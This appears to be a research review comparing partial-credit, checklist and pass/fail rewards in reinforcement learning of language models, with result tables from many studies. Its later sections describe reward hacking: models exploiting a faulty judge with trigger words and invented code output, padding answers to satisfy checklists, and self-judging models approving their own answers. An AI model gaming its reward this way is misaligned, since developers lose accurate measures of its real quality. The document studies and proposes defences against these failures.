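The pass/fail reward reinforces only the complete solution, and does so three times as strongly as the pass rate does. The pass rate reinforces each of the seven incomplete programs almost as much as the complete one. A rare solution may therefore take longer to become common under the pass rate, which would matter most on problems the model solves only once in many attempts. The run that switched to pass/fail and avoided the loss fits this explanation, but it is only one run.

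### Unlearning with graded penalties

In the unlearning experiments by Zaradoukas and colleagues, giving the most important forbidden terms a heavier penalty worked better than counting forbidden terms. The weighted reward started at 1 and subtracted a weight for each forbidden term that appeared, down to a minimum of 0.

The weights came from PageRank, an algorithm originally designed to rank web pages by their links, which here ranked terms by how closely they were connected to the person to be forgotten. For example, the writer Stephen King's name and major works got the highest weights when he was the person to be forgotten. Because PageRank put most of the weight on a few terms, the researchers also tried two ways of spreading it more evenly.

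The researchers trained Phi-3-Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, using GRPO with groups of eight answers. The table shows the average score on three tests of how much the model still revealed about 20 people after 1,500 steps. The tests measured overlap with the correct answers, so a lower score means the model forgot more.

| Training reward | Remaining knowledge |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.608 |
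| Pass/fail | 0.382 |
| Number of forbidden terms | 0.393 |
| Original PageRank weights | 0.381 |
| Weights spaced evenly by rank | 0.384 |
| PageRank weights smoothed with a softmax | 0.362 |

Only the smoothed weights clearly beat pass/fail, and the researchers selected them using the same benchmark, so the final advantage of 0.02 is probably somewhat overstated.

The difference in speed is more impressive, with the smoothed-weight reward reducing the model's knowledge by 25.2% after 100 steps, compared with 13.3% for pass/fail. General ability stayed about the same under all the rewards, but every method also damaged some knowledge of related subjects.

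The reported standard deviations, mostly between 0.14 and 0.22 on the forgetting tests, measure how much results varied among the 20 people. They don't show how much the results would change if the researchers repeated the training.

### Rewriting search queries

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to turn questions into search queries. The pass/fail reward was 1 if a passage containing the answer appeared near the top of the search results. A graded retrieval reward increased when the search found several such passages and ranked them higher, and decreased when the query was malformed or dropped important words.

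A third reward added a checklist based on expert assessments of about 100 queries. A language model scored each query from 0 to 2 on whether it preserved the question's intent, named the right people or things, was specific, and was well formed. These criteria are graded instead of yes/no, but the reward is still a weighted average.

The researchers used GRPO with groups of eight queries and tested the models on about 9,000 questions. The middle column gives the share of groups with unequal rewards before training.

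| Method | Groups with unequal rewards | Answer found in top three |
|---|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | – | 71.9% |
| Rewriting by a prompted model | – | 67.9% |
| Pass/fail reward | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Retrieval score with a few levels | 17.5% | 68.5% |
| Graded retrieval reward | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded retrieval reward plus checklist | 43.9–44.6% | 73.6–74.0% |

The six-point gap between pass/fail and the best checklist run overstates the benefit of grading. The graded runs replaced groups whose rewards were all equal, but the pass/fail run did not. It had so few useful groups that it hardly learned anything, and its final score matched that of the untrained prompted model.

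Difficult questions also don't seem to be the main reason so few groups were useful. All eight queries failed in only 18.3% of groups. If this figure and the 6.5% describe the same kind of groups, all eight succeeded in about 75%. Choosing harder questions might have helped the pass/fail reward considerably.

The two graded rewards allow a cleaner comparison because they used the same resampling. Adding the checklist raised the success rate by up to 2.1 points, or about 185 questions. Three runs with different checklist weights finished within 0.4 points of one another, which suggests that the result is fairly stable even though no setting was repeated. Two language models not used in training also rated the resulting answers slightly higher.

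The graded retrieval reward alone did no better than searching with the original question. Its penalty for dropped words may have taught the model to change the question very little. Having more groups with unequal rewards gave the model more to learn from, but the training was useful only with the checklist.

Changing the search depth between training and testing gave a similar result. When tested with the top three passages, a model trained on retrieval alone with the top ten scored 3.0 points lower than one trained with the top three. With the checklist, this loss was at most 0.4 points. The checklist scores the query itself, so it depends less on how many passages the search returns.

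### Partial credit for several problems at once

The experiments by Yang and colleagues with three mathematics problems in one prompt mainly measure token use rather than the effect of partial credit. They rewarded the share of problems solved within a shared limit of 8,000 tokens. The comparison was ordinary GRPO on one problem at a time, with a limit of 32,000 tokens.

| Model | Tokens per step, one problem | Tokens per step, three problems | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training on three problems |
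|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 975,464 | 174,957 | 75.3% | 77.7% |
| 8B | 793,832 | 165,788 | 68.8% | 69.7% |

The method used about 80% fewer tokens per step, and average accuracy over nine benchmarks rose slightly. But the paper doesn't give the accuracy of the models trained on one problem at a time, so it can't show which approach trains a better model. It also doesn't compare the total tokens each approach needs to reach the same accuracy.

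The number of problems, the token limit and the reward all changed at once. A direct test would keep the three-problem prompts and the 8,000-token limit, and give a reward only when all three answers are correct. That reward would probably be very sparse at first, because the model in the 8B run solved an average of 14% of the problems over the first 50 steps. If the three results were independent, it would have solved all three only 0.3% of the time. By the last 50 steps, the average had risen to 51% and responses had become 27% shorter, so the model was at least able to learn from partial credit.

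### Checklists compared with ratings and reward models

The best-known results for checklist rewards don't compare them with pass/fail rewards. *Rubrics as Rewards* compared its checklists with a language model's overall rating of each answer, which is already a graded score. Its best method showed the judge the whole checklist but asked for one overall score. On HealthBench, this method achieved a relative improvement of up to about 30% over the rating. This is good evidence that a checklist helps a judge, but it is little evidence about the effect of averaging separate verdicts on the checklist items.

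*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* introduced RLCF, which used checklist scores to choose the better and worse of two answers, then trained the model on these pairs. Compared with existing reward models and other language-model judges, RLCF was the only method that improved the starting model on all five benchmarks, including gains of 4 points on FollowBench, 6 on InFoBench and 3 on Arena-Hard. The size of the checklist scores affected which pairs RLCF chose, but the scores weren't used as rewards in a policy gradient.

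*CM2* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to use tools over several turns of conversation, with a checklist for each turn. The agent scored 8 to 12 points higher on three benchmarks than the same model after supervised training. This shows that reinforcement learning with a checklist can work where no program can verify the whole task, but not how well the agent would have done if trained with a single pass/fail verdict on the same conversations.

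All three studies support checklists as a practical way to train on open-ended tasks. They are weaker evidence that partial credit helps, because the judge also learns from a checklist what to look for. As in the IFEval experiment, this second difference could explain some of the gains.

### Results side by side

| Study | Task | Comparison | Result for the graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Code, 3 models | Share of tests passed against passing all tests | −2.2 to +0.3 points with one attempt, −2.3 to −1.7 with 16 |
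| Wang and colleagues | Code, with revisions | Plain pass rate against pass/fail | −0.8 points on average |
| Wang and colleagues | Code, with revisions | Reweighted tests plus pass/fail against discounted pass/fail | +2.4 points on average |
| Zaradoukas and colleagues | Unlearning | Count of forbidden terms against pass/fail | Slightly worse forgetting |
| Zaradoukas and colleagues | Unlearning | Smoothed importance weights against pass/fail | Slightly better forgetting; matched pass/fail in a third of the steps |
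| Bansal and colleagues | Search queries | Retrieval score plus checklist against pass/fail | +6 points, but only the graded runs resampled uninformative groups |
| Yang and colleagues | Mathematics, three problems per prompt | Share solved against single-problem GRPO | About 80% fewer tokens per step; no comparison of accuracy |
| *Rubrics as Rewards* | Medical advice | Checklist against an overall rating | Up to about 30% higher score; no pass/fail comparison |
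| RLCF | Following instructions | Checklist against reward models and other judges | Only method to improve all five benchmarks; no pass/fail comparison |
| *CM2* | Tool use | Checklist training against supervised training only | +8 to +12 points; no pass/fail comparison |

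## How does training on partial credit go wrong?

Training on partial credit goes wrong when earning more credit is easier than writing a better answer. Inconsistent judging mostly slows learning, but if the judge keeps making the same mistake, every step pushes the model in the same wrong direction, and longer training can make the answers worse. In one medical experiment, checklist scores rose while answers grew almost four times as long, and the trained model won only 3% of comparisons with the untrained one. Giving a much larger reward to answers that meet every item than to near misses partly helps, but pass/fail rewards have most of the same problems.

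### Errors that average out and errors that training exploits

Let e(y) be the average error in the reward of answer y over repeated judging. It adds this term to the expected policy gradient:

E[e(y)s]

As before, a constant error drops out, and an error that depends just on whether an answer is correct only shrinks the signal by the factor α. If the judge scores one kind of answer too highly, such as answers that open confidently, sampling more answers does not reduce the error term. Credit for failing answers has the same effect when the goal is strict success, because it is a repeatable difference between the reward and the goal.

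Gupta and Joshi call a repeatable false pass exploitable if the model produces the output that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce that output. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that the same mistake is less serious in ordinary evaluation, where it only adds noise to a fixed set of answers.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested the difference by training two small models to add decimal numbers with a pass/fail reward. With a correct judge, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. They then built specific errors into the judge.

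| Judge's error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower progress, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower progress, similar final level |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the correct one | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

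The last two errors differ only in the trigger word. Models that learned to write "Certainly" still did most of the arithmetic correctly, while models that learned to write "python" produced code with invented output. The damage therefore depended on the behaviour that came with the trigger and on how common that behaviour was at the start.

The judge's initial error rate predicted final accuracy poorly. A judge that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but training with it led to lower final accuracy.

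### Failing answers that beat worse ones

GRPO compares answers within a group, so a failing answer gets a positive advantage whenever its reward is above the group mean. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from training a model to pick the correct one of two solutions. A right choice earned 1 or 0.5, depending on how confident the model was, and a wrong or undecided one earned −1 or −2. In one group the mean reward was −1.125, so a wrong choice with a reward of −1 got an advantage of +0.125. In one batch early in training, 18% of the answers failed but had positive advantages.

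CoRPO raises the baseline to a minimum standard of correctness:

b = max(correctness threshold, group mean)

The threshold here was 0. A group of eight with seven rewards of −1 and one of −2 has the mean used in the example, and the table shows the group's advantages before division by the standard deviation.

| | Seven answers with −1 | One answer with −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean as baseline | 0.125 | −0.875 |
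| CoRPO | −1 | −2 |

The change of sign doesn't alter the expected gradient as long as every group for a prompt falls below the threshold, because CoRPO's baseline is then fixed. Suppose a model with one parameter writes two failing answers equally often, one worth −1 and the other −2. The average update towards the better answer is 0.25 whether the baseline is −1.5 or 0. With a baseline of 0, each update makes the sampled answer less likely, but more so for the worse one, so the better one still gains on average. Moving the baseline from −1.5 to 0 raises the variance of the update from 0 to 0.56. Any benefit of CoRPO on such prompts must therefore come from something other than the expected gradient, perhaps extra exploration from the noisier updates.

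Garg and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on coding or mathematics problems and tested it on both. The table gives average accuracy.

| Training problems | Test problems | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% |

CoRPO did slightly worse on the kind of problem used in training and the same or slightly better on the other kind. These differences are too small to settle whether giving failed attempts positive advantages does lasting harm.

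There is also a good argument for giving partial credit early. If every answer in a group fails, the differences between failures are the only guide to improvement. Halfway through training on coding, the model solved 87.0% of hard coding problems at least once in 16 attempts with GRPO and 75.6% with CoRPO. By the end, GRPO's lead had mostly disappeared, and the figures were 81.7% and 80.9%. A developer who could run only half the training would still have preferred GRPO on those problems.

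CoRPO is also awkward to combine with a plain checklist average. An answer that passes four of five checks scores 0.8, so a threshold that excludes it leaves a perfect answer with an advantage below 0.2. With twenty checks, an answer that fails one scores 0.95, and excluding it leaves a perfect answer with an advantage below 0.05.

### Answers that grow to satisfy more checks

Most checks require something to be present, so adding a sentence to an answer can satisfy another check but seldom makes it fail one it already passes. In RubricHub, a large collection of checklists for training, 90.2% of checks require something to be present and only 8.6% require something to be absent.

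*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) describes the checklist reward as a measure of recall, the share of the required content that an answer covers. The reward omits precision, the share of the answer that is both correct and necessary. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts, first with the usual weighted checklist and then with a reward that combines recall and precision. GPT-5.4 graded the results. It also compared answers produced after training with the untrained model's, without seeing the checklist.

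| | Untrained | Checklist reward | Recall and precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 22.6% | 35.7% | 32.5% |
| Precision | 46.6% | 25.5% | 53.2% |
| Average length in characters | 2,432 | 9,195 | 3,533 |
| Wins against the untrained model | – | 3.1% | 68.0% |

The checklist-trained model's answers were probably nearly as long as the 2,000-token limit allowed. The model passed 35.3% of the checks for including content, up from 20.3%, and 37.2% of the checks for leaving something out, down from 40.4%.

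To measure precision, a language model splits the answer into sentences. Each check has one point of credit, which the sentences that help to satisfy it share equally, so saying the same thing three times earns no more than saying it once. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold chosen by the judge. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and factually correct, and the reward is

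2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Under the harmonic mean, an answer with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.3 scores 0.45, while one with 0.6 on both scores 0.6. A plain average would give both answers 0.6. When Ryu and colleagues trained with the plain average, recall reached only 26.2%, because the model could make up for missing content with higher precision.

Smaller fixes to the checklist hardly helped. Adding two general checks, one for necessity and one for factual correctness, raised the win rate to only 4.3%. Giving more weight to checks that something is absent raised it to 8.5%, but answers were still about 9,100 characters long.

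The precision reward counts a sentence as necessary only if it helps satisfy a check on the list, so it can treat a useful point that the list omits as padding. The original problem also varies by subject. On science prompts, the checklist reward increased response length from 2,673 to 4,453 characters, and the trained model still won 38.6% of comparisons.

Shorter answers alone don't fix the problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical checklists and tested it on separate checks written by physicians, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training lowered the score on those checks from 54.1 to 26.0. Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter, but the score was only 27.1.

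### Easy checks that compensate for an important one

In a weighted sum, a reminder to drink water can earn as much as the correct decision about emergency care. The reminder is much easier to learn, and enough easy points can make up for getting the decision wrong.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured this incentive by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than a harmless paraphrase changed it. Other developers could run the same inexpensive test on their own checklists before training.

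The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the checks into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer satisfies every check in it. If the checks are independent, the benefit of raising one check's pass rate is proportional to the product of the other pass rates in its group. In a group of three, if the other two checks each pass half the time, that benefit is a quarter of the group's weight. ProRubric also adds to each group a clause naming a disqualifying fault, such as delaying urgent care.

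| Training reward | Physicians' checks | Checklist score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same checks in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

The results are averages over three training runs. Grouping the checks without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss, which is good evidence that the weighted sum caused part of it. The paper attributes most of the remaining loss to the fact that the groups' scores are still added together. That explanation is incomplete, because the version with a single group has no other group scores to add and did no better on the physicians' checks.

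Yu and colleagues protect essential checks more directly, by giving zero reward to any answer that fails one. Additional checks count only if the answer passes all the essential ones. Their method beat a pass/fail reward by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average across 15 benchmarks of questions about images. It also changed how the judge worked and how the scores were scaled, so we can't credit the gain to this rule alone.

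### Repeated checks and neglected qualities

General requirements such as "well-organized" appear in many checklists, so a model can earn credit on thousands of prompts by learning one template. *Rubric Dropout* tracked the effects by having two judges grade Qwen3-8B's answers to a separate set of prompts every 20 training steps. One judge was GPT-4o-mini, which also supplied the training rewards, and the other was the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. On medical prompts, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science prompts, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak, and late in training every answer reached the length limit.

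One judge being stricter than the other can't explain this, because a constant difference wouldn't make one score fall while the other rises.

The remedy is to omit a random part of the checklist at each training step, so that no template earns credit every time. The remaining checks are the same for every answer in a group. The table shows the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600.

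| Checks left out | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Peak scores differed much less, so dropout mainly limited the later decline. Even with half of the checks left out, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. POW3R, which gives more weight to checks whose verdicts differ between answers, scored 27.0% on the medical prompts, below the run with no intervention, possibly because it concentrates training on the checks the model is learning to exploit.

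Overlapping checks weaken dropout. Suppose training leaves out each check independently with probability f, and one requirement appears in r checks. The requirement disappears from the reward only if training leaves out all r of them, which has probability

f^r

When each check is dropped independently with probability f = 0.5, the bakery's two opening-hours checks are both dropped in 25% of steps. Four versions of one requirement would all be dropped in only 6%. In the remaining steps, at least one copy still rewards the same shortcut. Block dropout groups similarly worded checks and drops each group as a whole, so the requirement disappears with probability f. Models trained with block dropout scored higher with the stronger judge than those trained with independent dropout, in both subjects and at all three model sizes.

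It is less clear why dropout works. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, leaving out checks at random only rescales the average update and adds noise. Most of that noise affects answers whose advantage depends on a single check. This explanation is the paper's intuition, not an established mechanism.

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, sorted the checklist items for chat prompts into five areas, including factual reliability, safety and communication style. As the total reward rose, the style score stagnated and the score on checks for conciseness fell steadily. The part of the style score that the other areas couldn't predict also declined. That is weaker evidence, because this part would decline even if the style score stayed flat while the areas correlated with it rose.

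Their remedy normalises each area within the group and then averages the areas equally, much as GDPO does with separate rewards. Late in training, it averaged 72.5 on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, compared with 67.4 for the ordinary checklist reward and 69.5 for 50% dropout. Averaging the areas without normalising them scored 64.8. At step 600, chat answers under the remedy averaged 4,496 in length, compared with 5,180 under the ordinary reward. On medical prompts, where the areas already had more balanced weights, the remedy did about as well as dropout. As calculated earlier for GDPO, separate normalisation can give a lone mistaken verdict too much influence.

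Reweighting a checklist can't make it reward a quality it leaves out, so Xia and colleagues tried a reward model trained on human preferences. Training with that reward alone gave a score of 77.1 on Arena-Hard, well above any of their checklist-only rewards. Combining the checklist with the part of the preference score that the listed areas couldn't predict raised the result to 79.6. On chat, missing checks may matter more than badly weighted ones.

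### A model that approves its own answers

Using the model in training as its own judge saves the cost of a separate one, but it opens a second way to raise the reward. If both the answer probabilities π and the rewards R depend on the same parameters, the gradient of the expected reward has two parts:

Σ R(y)∇π(y) + Σ π(y)∇R(y)

The first part is the ordinary policy gradient. The second raises the rewards of answers the model already writes, which looks the same as real improvement in the measured reward. Dash and colleagues call the result "always-yes collapse". They also identify another cause: a model is likely to be overconfident about the answers that are easiest for it to write.

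In the run without safeguards, the IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 in 400 steps. Uniform leniency can't fully explain this fall. GRPO subtracts the group mean from each reward, which would cancel a uniform increase, and a judge that approved every answer would provide no training signal. The answers probably got worse because the leniency was uneven while the judge was becoming more lenient, or because learning to approve answers changed parameters that the model also uses to write them.

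The stabilised version, Soft-SVeRL, collects several verdicts on each check and trains the model on labelled examples of correct judging. It also reuses the model's recent answers as judging examples, but only where the repeated verdicts largely agree. If an answer failed overall, a penalty discourages "yes" verdicts on each of its checks that received at least one "yes".

| Self-judging run, 100 steps | IFEval score |
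|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9 |
| Labelled examples, three verdicts, strong penalty | 74.8 |
| Same with a weaker penalty | 75.6 |
| Replayed answers added | 76.3 |
| Eight verdicts instead of three | 77.0 |

The best run gained 3.1 points and did not collapse. But it lasted only a quarter as long as the run that collapsed, so it doesn't show that the safeguards would prevent collapse over 400 steps. It also needed labelled judging examples. The same starting model had gained 10.3 points in 500 steps with a separate 20-billion-parameter judge.

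### Keeping a gap below strict success

A reward can give partial credit and still set strict success well apart from a near miss. The one in Soft-SVeRL gives 1 to an answer that passes every check and a scaled-down share to any other:

reward = 1 if every check passes, otherwise β × (share of checks passed)

Setting β = 0 gives strict success, and β = 1 gives the plain checklist average. With β = 0.5, a response that passes four of five checks earns 0.4 instead of 0.8. The table shows the GRPO advantages for the four bakery pages.

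| | Page A | Page B | Page C | Page D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| β = 0.5 | 1.65 | −0.07 | −0.93 | −0.64 |
| β = 1 | 1.26 | 0.63 | −1.26 | −0.63 |

At β = 0.5, training no longer reinforces the page that misses only the word limit, but it still ranks that page above the two poor ones. If no page in the group passed every check, β would multiply every reward and GRPO's division would cancel it, so the model would get the same early credit as with a plain checklist. The gap therefore affects only groups that contain a success, and training can still reinforce a failing answer in a group of failures.

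Other rewards with a bonus for strict success follow the same pattern. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* adds a fixed bonus P to a score worth up to B. Apart from the penalties for harmful content, its reward is the formula above with β = B/(B + P), multiplied by a constant.

*AdvancedIF* (2025) compared three rewards for following instructions: strict success, the checklist average, and an equal mixture of the two (β = 0.5). Strict success scored 58.1, the mixture 55.7 and the average 53.6. The score fell roughly in proportion to the weight on partial credit, although the benchmark measures complete success and so favours training for it. The paper suggests that errors on individual checks may also have made the average noisier.

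A gap increases the effect of the judge's mistakes. With five checks and β = 0.5, one wrongly failed check lowers a perfect answer's reward by 0.6, compared with 0.2 without the gap.

### What pass/fail rewards have in common with checklists

A pass/fail reward with an accurate judge avoids two of these failures. A failing answer gets no reward for being better than the rest of its group, and a model can't make up for a missed requirement by meeting easy ones. If the judge passes a failing answer by mistake, training can still reinforce that answer.

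A pass/fail reward can still lead to padding and neglect of unlisted qualities. If most requirements ask for content, a longer answer is more likely to satisfy them all. After training with single-group ProRubric, which is in effect a pass/fail reward, the model's score on the physicians' checks was still 17 points lower than before training. In about two thirds of the groups of sampled answers, every answer also received the same reward, so much of the learning signal was lost. Using the same model to write and judge answers is risky under either reward, because it can learn to approve whole answers as easily as single checks.

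The arithmetic experiments used only pass/fail rewards, so models can exploit a judge's errors even without partial credit. Egashira and colleagues also tested using a correct judge at some training steps. Doing so at one step in ten was mostly enough to stop accuracy from levelling off, but preventing the collapse took a correct judge at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the behaviour that fooled the faulty judge and learned to combine it with correct answers.
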